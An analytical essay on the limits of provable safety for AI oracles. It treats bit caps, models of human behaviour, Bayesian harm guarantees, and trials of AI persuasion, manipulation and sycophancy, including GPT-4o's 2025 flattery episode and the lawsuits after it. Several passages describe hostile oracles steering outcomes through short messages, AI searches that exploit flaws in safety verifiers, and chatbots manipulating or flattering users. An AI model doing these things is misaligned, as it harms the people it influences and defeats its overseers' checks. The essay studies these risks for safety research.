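
In the dialogue about oracles, Bob objected that an AI with the wrong goals could steer the future through a choice between two policies. The objection can be put exactly. Let *a*(*y*) be what people do after they read message *y*, and let *h*(*a*) be the harm that follows from action *a*. A cap of *B* bits allows at most 2ᴮ different messages, so the worst possible harm is

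max *h*(*a*(*y*)) over those 2ᴮ messages.

The cap limits how many actions the AI can choose between, but not how harmful each action can be. A government that has prepared plans for both a ceasefire and an invasion can choose between them based on a one-bit message from the AI. The plans may run to thousands of pages, but the message doesn't need to include them because the government already has them.

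In an 1873 essay on determinism and free will, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used the term "singular points" for states in which an influence too small to measure can decide a large outcome. His examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside, a spark that kindles a forest, and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". Maxwell thought that higher beings have more of these points, and that every great human achievement depends on making use of them. If so, a short message among people has more chances to cause a large effect than a small push among rocks.

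Security engineers ran into a related problem with limits on rates. Moskowitz and Kang, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, describe a channel in which the first bit takes one unit of time, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. The first *n* bits take 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate is *n*/(2ⁿ − 1). This tends to zero as *n* grows, so the channel's capacity, defined as a long-run rate, is zero. Yet the first four bits arrive without error within 15 units of time, and four bits are more than enough to send a signal such as "GO".

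A cap on the total number of bits avoids this flaw. Moskowitz and Kang proposed a "small message criterion", which sets the tolerable length, sending time and accuracy of a hidden message. They suggested tightening it for more sensitive messages. The right cap therefore depends on what the messages are about, which a count of bits doesn't measure.

A forecast can help bring about the result it describes. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated an oracle whose profit forecasts influence investors and customers. In the simulation, a company's profit becomes 70 per cent of what it would have been without a published forecast, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 10 therefore earns 19 if the oracle forecasts 20 and 7 if it forecasts 00, although both forecasts are two digits long.

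Writers on oracles have nevertheless treated very short answers as a safety measure. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) lists yes-or-no answers among the proposed ways to control an oracle, while noting that an oracle can influence the world only through its user. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a yes-or-no oracle safe because neither answer is likely to get it released. They mean safe against escape, which is plausible. But an oracle can cause harm through its user without escaping, as the demolition crew's oracle could by answering "GO".

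### Requirements that refer to meaning or outcomes

The equal-measurements proof applies only to limits that depend on *m*(*d*). A safety specification can also contain other conditions, such as "the oracle answers 'GO' only if the building is empty". This condition distinguishes the two notes, and it might be provable if reliable sensors covered every room. But it refers to the state of the building, so it needs a world model, and whoever writes it must know what "GO" means to the crew.

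A person can write such a condition by hand for one familiar question. An oracle that designs new things would need a separate condition for each kind of output, and general physical limits were meant to make that work unnecessary.

A limit on bits is still valuable if people have checked every answer it permits, as with Armstrong and O'Rourke's list. It can also give a weaker guarantee without a complete check. Suppose that people would face a disaster with probability *q* if they picked one of the 2ᴮ messages at random and acted on it. If a hostile oracle picks the message instead, and people respond to each message just as they would have done anyway, the probability of disaster is at most

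2ᴮ*q*.

This holds because the chance that at least one message would lead to disaster is no greater than the sum of the chances for each message. If a random answer leads to disaster one time in a billion, a hostile oracle with 10 bits, which allow 1,024 messages, can raise the risk to at most about one in a million. For the demolition crew, a random note brings down the occupied building half the time, so the bound is 2 × ½ = 1, which gives no protection. A cap on bits is therefore most useful to people who would be almost safe even if they followed random answers.

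### Extending the limit to everything that follows

The chief's hand, the button and the detonator are also physical objects, so a limit could cover the energy released anywhere within a kilometre during the day after the crew receives the note. With a cap of one gigajoule, the note "GO" fails because the charges release 4.2 gigajoules, and "NO" passes if nothing else nearby releases much energy. This cap is purely physical, and the equal-measurements proof does not rule it out, because the two notes now have different measurements.

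But nobody can find this quantity by examining the slip. A proof that a note stays within the cap needs a world model that includes what the chief does after reading it. The chief's brain obeys the laws of physics, but those laws alone don't determine whether the chief trusts the oracle or what the crew agreed that morning that "GO" would mean. The model would also need facts about particular people, and the proof would be only as reliable as those facts.

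The cap would also stop the crew from doing its job. Demolishing the building after everyone has left releases the same 4.2 gigajoules as demolishing it with people inside. The original proof also applies to these two possible futures, since they have equal totals of energy, copies and bits. The specification can distinguish them only if it covers what happens to the people in the building, for example through a cap on the pressure on any human body, like the caps for robots that work beside people. The world model would then need to include where everyone is, as well as what the chief will do.

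Maxwell thought human conduct was often predictable, because singular points, where a small cause can have a large effect, take up only a small part of a life. We can predict crowds with statistics, and individuals in matters where their character is settled. But the demolition proof has to cover a singular point, when one person reads one word and decides whether to press a button.

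## What happens when a proof must cover human behaviour

A proof about the demolition crew's note needs a world model that includes the crew chief. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that many proofs will have to cover people, but they doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and in a form that others can inspect. A program that predicted people that well would be a general AI, so its users would have to trust one AI to check another. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a less demanding model that covers what people might do without predicting what they will do.

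### Listing what people might do

A nondeterministic model of people lists the behaviours that a person might show, without probabilities. The term comes from the theory of computation, where a nondeterministic machine may have several permitted next steps and no rule for choosing between them. Let *B* be the list, and let *h*(*d*, *b*) be the harm that follows when people respond to output *d* with behaviour *b*. The output passes if

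*h*(*d*, *b*) ≤ *c* for every *b* in *B*,

where *c* is the most harm that the specification accepts. A behaviour here is a complete way of responding, such as "fire if the note reads 'GO' and otherwise wait". If the list contains only this obedient chief, the note "NO" passes. If it also contains a chief who fires whatever the note reads, neither note passes.

The proof holds as long as the chief's real behaviour is somewhere on the list. Ammann calls this kind of model a sound overapproximation in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the exact temperature. In Ammann's main example, someone wants a guarantee that a virus cannot infect humans. They check every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. They don't have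 to simulate a human body, but the check also rejects some useful gene therapies.

That check works because human cells have a limited set of surface proteins, which biologists can catalogue. Nobody has a comparable catalogue of the ways a page of text can lead someone to act, so whoever writes the list of behaviours has to decide where to stop. A short list may omit things people really do, but each added behaviour makes the requirement stricter, and a long list may rule out everything useful.

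### Three pages and three lists

Suppose an oracle prints one page and one person reads it. The specification requires that the reader injure nobody during the following week. The page might be blank, a soup recipe, or a letter urging the reader to attack a neighbour. Whether the specification can be proved depends on which behaviours the model of the reader allows.

| Output | The reader may do anything | The reader never reacts | The reader ignores or obeys the page |
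|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Soup recipe | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Inciting letter | Fails | Passes | Fails |

If a safety proof must allow for anything people might do, it must allow for a reader who looks at a blank page and then hits someone. No proof can exclude this, so nothing the oracle could print, not even a blank page, can be proven safe.

Comparing each page with no page at all doesn't solve this problem. One way is to subtract the worst harm that could happen without the page from the worst that could happen with it. When the reader may do anything, the two are equal, so even the inciting letter appears to add no harm. Another way is to make the comparison separately for each behaviour on the list. But the list includes a reader who stays peaceful without a page and turns violent on seeing a blank one, so the blank page fails again.

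If the reader in the model never reacts and would have had a peaceful week anyway, every page counts as safe. The proof is valid, but it rests on the assumption that no harm can happen through people.

The list on which readers either ignore or obey the page gives the results most people would want, but those results depend on a false empirical assumption about readers. A page that falsely accuses a neighbour of poisoning the reader's dog would pass because it contains no instructions, yet some readers would attack the neighbour. Adding readers who act on whatever the page claims could catch this page, but whoever writes the list would then need to know what people do when they believe such an accusation. The recipe is not entirely safe either, because a reader might serve the soup to a guest who is allergic to celery. A list that includes careless hosts would rule out every recipe with a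 common allergen.

In the comments on Ammann's post, one reader asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another proposed assuming that people are safe from any hostile message shorter than *N* bits. In the demolition crew example, a single bit is enough to cause harm. The commenter who proposed the assumption admitted that nobody knows a good value for *N*, and that a thousand hostile bits in a minute may be more dangerous than a thousand spread over a year.

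### Allowing a small increase in risk

A specification can also limit probabilities. Martinez Suñe, defending guaranteed safe AI in an online discussion, stressed that the approach does not depend on promising a failure rate of zero. Let *p*₀ be the probability that a reader does harm without the output, and *p* the probability with it. The output passes if

*p* − *p*₀ ≤ *ε*

for some small *ε*. A blank page now passes in any realistic model, because it leaves readers as likely to do harm as they were before. The recipe passes if careless hosts are rare enough, and the letter fails if enough readers would obey it.

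The acceptable value of *ε* depends on how many people the output reaches, because the expected number of extra cases among *N* readers is up to *Nε*. An increase of one in a million is negligible for a single reader, but across a billion readers it means a thousand extra cases on average. To keep that average below one, *ε* must be less than one in a billion.

Effects this small are almost impossible to measure. Suppose 100 in every million people would injure someone during a given period anyway, and reading a page raises that number to 101. A trial with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect would need about 1.6 billion people who had read the page and another 1.6 billion who had not. The figure for *ε* in a proof would therefore have to come mostly from a theory of how people behave.

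A limit on each reader's risk also doesn't account for whether readers react together. One page might give each of a billion readers an independent one-in-a-million chance of turning violent, which would lead to about a thousand attacks scattered across the world. Another might have a one-in-a-million chance of catching on and turning all billion readers violent at once, and otherwise no effect. Both pages have the same risk per reader and the same expected number of attacks, so the limit can't distinguish them. Doing so requires a separate limit on the chance of a very large number of attacks and a model of how readers influence one another.

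Engineers can often avoid this problem because people's independent choices average out, as in the total electricity demand of a million households. Ammann considers guaranteed safe AI less suitable where the outcome depends on individuals whose actions do not average out, such as the crew chief. Even a billion readers' responses may not average out if the readers discuss a page with one another.

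### Pages unlike any that people have read

Anyone modelling how readers will respond to a text has to rely on how readers responded to earlier texts. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations, and expect powerful AI to create such situations. Even a long record of safe operation can become outdated if people change their habits, as when drivers get used to self-driving cars and behave more aggressively around them.

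Errors in a model of human behaviour matter much more when an AI searches for the best output. Suppose a model of readers wrongly classifies one page in a billion as safe. An author who writes without regard to the model's mistakes will almost never produce such a page. But an AI that examines a trillion candidate pages will find about a thousand of them, and a hostile AI that can recognise them will choose one.

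This can happen even if the AI is not hostile. If someone asks for the page that will sell the most soup, the search favours pages with unusually strong effects on readers. These pages are the least like those in the data, and the best of them may influence readers in a way that the model leaves out. The model's builders could learn about such pages by showing them to people, but the proof was supposed to come before anyone read them.

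A list of behaviours has the same weakness as a list of known poisons, because the AI can search for a page that provokes a reaction that is not on the list.

To deal with errors in the world model, Ammann proposes to keep checking it during use. A monitor compares events with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler, more cautious system when the two diverge. This suits a power grid, where the cautious system can take over before a blackout. With a published text, the monitor would notice a problem only after people had begun to act on what they had read, and the cautious system could not make them forget it.

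### Keeping many theories about people

A safety system can keep many models instead of one and act on the most pessimistic one that is still plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory of the world that fits the evidence, and one of the theories is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee approves an action only when its most worried member considers the risk acceptable, the true risk is acceptable too.

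Real theories are not equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues weight them by Bayes' rule. The rule raises or lowers each theory's prior probability according to how well the theory predicts the data, and the result is its posterior probability. The safety system ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction *α* of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It blocks an action if the probability of harm under any kept theory exceeds a chosen threshold.

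Let *π* be the prior probability of the true theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that if *α* < *δπ*, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true risk never exceeds the highest estimate among the theories kept, however long the system runs. The proof works because data seldom count heavily against the theory that generated them. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below *δπ*, which is high enough to keep that theory in the set.

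Suppose, for illustration, that three theories remain about how a reader will respond to the inciting letter.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that the letter leads to violence |
|---|---|---|
| Readers ignore such letters | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A few readers are easily led | 9.9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| The letter uses a new technique that often works | 0.1% | 1 in 5 |

The average of the theories' risk estimates, weighted by plausibility, is about 3 in 10,000. With *α* = 0.01, the system drops the theory about a new technique, and the highest remaining estimate is 1 in 1,000. But if the true theory had a prior of 1 per cent and the designers want 95 per cent confidence, *α* must be below 0.0005. The system must then keep all three theories and treat the risk as 1 in 5.

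This caution makes a system less useful. Bengio and colleagues tested it in a simulated gambling game with ten levers, in which a reward above a certain size made the machine explode. They ran 10,000 rounds for each setting. When *α* was close to zero, the system rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When *α* was near 1, it rarely intervened and the machine often exploded. Middling values did about as well as averaging the theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. A system that gives weight to very unlikely theories about readers would similarly reject most pages, because for almost any page, some theory will predict that it is dangerous.

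The bound also assumes that the true theory is among those considered and has a prior above zero. The game met this condition by design, because the rewards depended on a list of ten zeros and ones, and the player considered all 1,024 possible lists. Nobody can write out every possible theory of how people respond to text. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online commentary on the result, argues that checking this condition amounts to checking that the world model is adequate, which was the original problem. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing and the data are independent samples, belief settles on the theories closest to it. But the theory that is closest on ordinary pages may still be badly wrong about a very different page.

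The system must also learn what counts as harm, which it treats as an event that either happens or does not. As long as the records are accurate, they fit the theory that this event is the harm itself and the theory that it is someone recording harm equally well. Bengio and colleagues show that both can stay in the set of theories the system considers until the records are first wrong. If tampering with the records counts as harmful under the theory about real harm, the system can block the first attempt. Records of harm from text may be wrong without any tampering, because someone who loses their savings after reading bad advice may never connect the loss to the advice. Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to stop an AI from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

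### Whose minds to model

In all these examples the model's builder knows who will read the page. Andrew Dickson, one of the critics Ammann set out to answer, objects that nobody can know this about a chatbot's reply. The recipient may post it on social media, put it into a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the builder cannot tell which parts of the world, or whose minds, to model. Dickson adds that true statements and genuine photographs can mislead when taken out of context, so the model would also need to cover the settings in which the reply might later appear.

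A nondeterministic model could in principle cover every possible reader, but it would have to include the most suggestible and the most violent people alive, and few outputs are safe to show to all of them.

In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, David Manheim answers such critics by changing what has to be proved. We call someone a safe driver even though another car could hit them, because we judge whether their own driving causes accidents. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of rules that expresses this idea mathematically. Manheim argues that if a car obeys the rules and its sensors work, any accident will be someone else's fault. The proof does not require predictions about other drivers, only the assumption that they follow the rules.

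One commenter objected that the proof assumes pedestrians also follow the rules. Manheim added more conditions to the post, such as nobody jumping out in front of the car outside a crossing. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, commented that safety in an open world cannot be proved, since this would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty. He suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim agreed and added "Modulo Assumptions" to the title.

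Manheim extends the argument to an AI that explains how to make a biological weapon. The AI would only enable someone else to do harm, but the law already forbids people from giving material help to an attack, and a specification could forbid AI from doing the same. Manheim admits this would be hard to formalise, but considers it far easier than modelling a pathogen's effects on the whole human body. The rule could also be cautious, blocking many harmless answers so that very few harmful ones get through.

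This largely answers Dickson's objection for the inciting letter, because a rule against incitement applies to the letter whoever ends up reading it. But the proof then guarantees only that the AI kept to its duties, and readers may still do serious harm with a page that broke no rule. The duties can also be hard to define without referring to what the AI knows, since under human law a helper's liability often depends on whether they knew what the help was for. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a related requirement, that an AI never give advice it believes to be harmful. Verifying this would need a reliable way to read an AI's beliefs, which is difficult when nobody understands its internal workings.

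Ammann largely concedes Dickson's point about chatbots, writing that natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. Ammann recommends guaranteed safe AI for power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. A commenter who had attended the workshop where the original proposal took shape objected that advocates cite well-understood, closed systems when they argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of AI in general when they argue that it is necessary. The objection is strong in the case of an oracle whose answers people read, because the approach is least feasible where those answers can do harm by changing what people do.

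Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply to doubts about world models. They argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is a reasonable argument that such models can exist, but it does not show that people could inspect one. An attacker also needs less accuracy than a defender, because a plan to manipulate people may be worth trying even if it works one time in ten, while a guarantee has to cover every plan.

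### Young's theorem about incomplete specifications

The difficulties so far might be practical ones, which better models of people could reduce. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, offers a theorem in support of the view that no specification can be complete, provided that harm is defined outside the system. Let *O* be the truth about whether something is harmful, and let *I* be the specification. The entropy *H*(*O*) is the average number of bits needed to settle whether a case is harmful. Young's theorem is that the mutual information between the two is always smaller:

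*I*(*O*; *I*) < *H*(*O*).

Information theory does guarantee part of this. For any two quantities,

*I*(*O*; *I*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *I*),

where *H*(*O* | *I*) is the uncertainty about harm that remains once the specification is known. This remainder cannot be negative, so *I*(*O*; *I*) ≤ *H*(*O*). The strict inequality holds exactly when the remainder is greater than zero, which means that the specification leaves some cases unsettled. Young's proof assumes this when it takes *O* to contain information that is not in *I*. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young attributes the result to the data processing inequality and the "externality" of harm. The data processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot add information about its source, yields only "at most". The word "strictly" comes from externality, and so from the assumption.

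Ambiguity about harm, meaning *H*(*O*) > 0, isn't enough to make the inequality strict. Suppose half of all pages are harmful, so that *H*(*O*) is one bit, and let *I* be the specification's verdict on a page. If the verdict is always right, *I*(*O*; *I*) is also one bit and the two sides are equal. Perhaps no real specification could always be right about harm, and the trouble with lists of human behaviour is a good reason to think so. But that is a claim about people and language that the theorem takes as a premise.

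Even where the strict inequality holds, it does not show that a specification is unsafe. Young proposes the ratio *I*(*O*; *I*)/*H*(*O*) as a measure of how well an AI is aligned. If half of all pages are harmful, a specification that correctly judges 89 per cent of harmful pages and 89 per cent of harmless ones scores about 0.5, even though it lets through about one in nine harmful pages. A conservative specification that rejects every harmful page and half of the harmless ones scores only 0.31.

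*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives a limit where Young assumes one. It proves that when an AI pursues a written objective in place of what people really value, the objective must contain a minimum number of bits about those values for the result to be safe. The minimum depends partly on how safe the result must be and on how reliably a well-informed AI could bring about any given outcome. The proof assumes that the value of each outcome is statistically independent of the value of every other, but human values are more regular. Someone who learns that poisoning a well is bad also learns something about poisoning a river, so a real objective might need fewer bits than the theorem requires.

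## Outputs that persuade or manipulate

A page that falsely accuses a neighbour of poisoning the reader's dog does harm only if someone reads it, believes it, decides to act and then acts. A physicist could take measurements at each of these steps, but the measurements would all leave out something that matters to whether the page does harm.

| Step | What instruments could record | What they would miss |
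|---|---|---|
| Printing | Ink, paper and number of characters | Whether the accusation is true |
| Reading | Light entering the eye, time spent on each line | Whether the reader trusts the page |
| Believing and deciding | Blood flow and electrical activity in the brain | What the reader now thinks of the neighbour, and why |
| Acting | Force and energy of a blow | Whether the reader would have struck the neighbour anyway |

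Brain scans come closest to recording a belief. But researchers have to work out, largely person by person, what a pattern of activity means.

If someone reads text written by an AI and then hits another person, measuring the blow can't show whether the reader would have struck it anyway. Researchers can estimate the text's effect on a group by giving it to a randomly chosen half and comparing the two halves. The best evidence on how AI changes minds comes from trials of this kind.

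### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and flattery

Suppose a retired teacher asks a chatbot whether to move their savings into a risky fund. In rational persuasion, the chatbot gives the teacher true facts and sound reasons to weigh, such as the fund's fees and its losses in bad years. It could instead manipulate the teacher, for example by falsely warning that the chance to invest ends tonight. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. The paper treats deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, as a special case. The chatbot might deceive the teacher by inventing a record of profits.

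A chatbot can flatter people by telling them what they want to hear, which AI researchers call sycophancy. If the teacher already leans towards the fund, the chatbot praises the plan, whatever its merits.

Fact-checking would catch the invented profits, but manipulation doesn't require falsehoods. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. Conversely, a warning about tonight's deadline is useful if the deadline exists.

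Akbulut and colleagues say manipulation can do two kinds of harm. It always does "process harm", because it undermines the person's judgement, but it does "outcome harm" only if it succeeds and leaves the person worse off.

### More claims and less accuracy

The largest trials so far measured changes in political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models and then rated the statement again. The models had instructions to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

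Conversations with a model lasted about nine minutes and changed opinions by an average of 9.4 points. They changed opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. In the first study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later.

Using personal information to tailor arguments to each person added less than half a point to AI's persuasive effect, though many people had feared that AI would persuade this way. Facts mattered more, as models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

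Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the main model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. An AI that searched through a trillion pages would do the same on a much larger scale.

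Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Automated checks, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of 466,769 claims as accurate. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and almost 30 per cent of their claims were inaccurate.

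The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Requiring every claim to be true would therefore improve what people learn but probably leave most of the persuasive effect intact.

### Persuasion at human speed

Later trials compared AI with experts and tested something close to a limit on information flow. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching that let debaters practise against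 the AI and see what it would have written in their place did not close the gap.

The researchers then limited the AI to about 50 words per message and a minute and a half per reply, roughly the debaters' own pace. It lost its advantage over the coached debaters but still moved opinions by nearly 10 points. The limits cut its output in a typical conversation from about 1,900 words to about 350, but reduced its effect on opinions by less than a third. They also made the AI less informative, and people's ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points.

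Listeners were also poor at spotting false claims. Their suspicion that a persuader was lying or making things up barely correlated with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

### Signatures and donations

AI can persuade people to act as well as change their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) reports two trials, with 14,779 UK adults in total, that measured whether people signed real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and child poverty. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. After a persuasive conversation with an AI lasting about seven minutes, people were more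 likely to sign than those who had chatted about a neutral topic, by 12.8 percentage points in the first trial and 19.7 points in the second.

The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. In the second trial, giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support for a petition and the worst for getting signatures, although it still increased signing by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine techniques, such as asking for small commitments and planning when to sign, increased it by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who already did. Text can lead someone to act on a belief they already have, which a model that tracked only readers' beliefs would not capture.

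Another experiment in the comparison with experts used real money. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but the charity still had the money from the first one. A brief change of mind can have permanent results if the person acts before it fades, for example by ordering a demolition.

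Signing a petition and giving away a few pence take little effort or money, and nobody knows whether similar conversations would lead people to do more demanding things at the same rate. Perhaps few people would sit through the conversation outside a paid study.

### A laboratory test of manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AI manipulation in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One group talked with a Gemini 3 Pro model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. A second group talked with a model that also had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive. A third group read cards that argued for one side. Participants could then back their decision with part of a bonus payment. The funds and supplements were fictitious, and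 the researchers told participants this afterwards.

In the policy studies, 30.3 per cent of replies from the model with manipulative instructions contained at least one of eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. The model without those instructions used the tactics in 8.8 per cent of its replies, but the two were about equally effective. In finance and health, the manipulative instructions had some additional effect on beliefs but no significant effect on behaviour.

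Some tactics may even have backfired. People moved less towards the model's goal in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more in conversations where it maligned other people. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing. Still, a verifier that counted manipulative phrases would have been a poor predictor of what people did. Participants in India also often responded differently from those in the UK and the US, so a limit that worked for one group of readers might not work for another.

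### What an average can hide

An average shift of 1.9 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved by about two points, or that one person in fifty moved by 95 and nobody else moved. The second is far more worrying if the belief is that a neighbour deserves to be beaten.

An average can hide the effect of flattery. If a chatbot reinforces its users' existing leanings, pushing half of them ten points towards a belief and the other half ten points away from it, the average shift is zero. The trials on political opinion would not detect this, because they measured movement towards a position the researchers had chosen.

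Serious harm is even harder to study, because researchers can't ethically try to cause it. About 6,700 people talked with a model in the DeepMind studies. Even if none of them had been seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could have been as high as about 1 in 2,200 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, or some 45,000 people among 100 million users.

Large effects in a trial can overstate real-world influence. A ten-point shift in agreement does not imply a ten-point shift in an election, and rival campaigns may use equally persuasive AI. Discussing the petition trials, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to influencing people with AI may be getting them to engage with it.

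### The April 2025 ChatGPT update and the lawsuits

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised bad ideas and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". Florida later quoted those words in a lawsuit, according to PPC Land. OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback, including users' approval of individual replies. People tend to reward agreement, so training for approval can produce flattery even when no one asks for it.

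Several US states have sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT's agreeableness. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that users would trust it, and that as a result it reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged people to harm themselves or others, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). They also accuse the company of misleading consumers about safety and creating a public nuisance. No court has found these claims to be true.

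Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports OpenAI's reply that it had introduced age-specific protections and would keep improving them. OpenAI also offered to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that some of the allegations may concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI launched a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards. The states argue that the new safeguards do not show that the product is now safe enough.

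Families have also sued OpenAI. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes a case over the suicide of a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that changed how he saw life and death. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that in an earlier case, over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed any harm at least partly to misuse of the product.

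In such cases a court has to decide what a particular person would have done without the chatbot. A research trial with thousands of participants estimates only how often a conversation changes what people do. The petition trial found about 20 extra signatures per 100 people, but nobody can identify which signers would otherwise have refused.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what counts as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe four elements that a definition might include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They focus on AI systems that manipulate people without their designers wanting them to.

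A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a diagram with arrows from the system's action to everything the action affects, and on to the reward. If a path to the reward runs through someone's beliefs or feelings, the system has an incentive to change them. With GPT-4o, such a path ran from the reply through the user's approval to the reward. Some training methods are designed to remove such incentives.

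A system may have an incentive and never act on it. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Intent in this sense doesn't require consciousness. One possible test is to change how a person responds and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent.

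Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence is persuasion when the person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it, and coercion when they know but do not agree. In the petition trials, the models had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, which made much of their influence covert even when they gave good reasons.

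To identify harm, someone has to compare the person's life with what it would have been without the influence, and people's opinions change even without it. Someone who reads the news may end up with quite different beliefs and be better off for it. Carroll and colleagues accept that any line between good and bad changes of belief will involve values and politics. Counting all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid drawing that line, but it would also cover a program that orders maths exercises so that students learn more.

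Identifying an AI system's incentive to manipulate requires knowing how people trained it, and identifying its intent requires knowing how it chooses its outputs. Whether its influence is covert or harmful depends on what the listener understood and would otherwise have done. Measuring a message's energy and length is not enough to determine any of these.

### The ban in Article 5 of the EU AI Act

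The European Union has turned similar ideas into law. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (Kong, 2025) quotes the provision in full.

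The word "purposefully" is hard to apply to a system like the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, which flattered users although its makers had not asked for flattery. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) propose interpreting the word by looking at the system's own incentives, intent and covertness. Intent would then mean a systematic pattern of influence, which separates manipulation from accident. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists other options, including the intention of the designer or user and, as in negligence law, whether someone could have foreseen the harm. Foreseeability would make the ban easier to apply to flattery, because a company that trains a chatbot on users' approval can predict that it may learn to please them.

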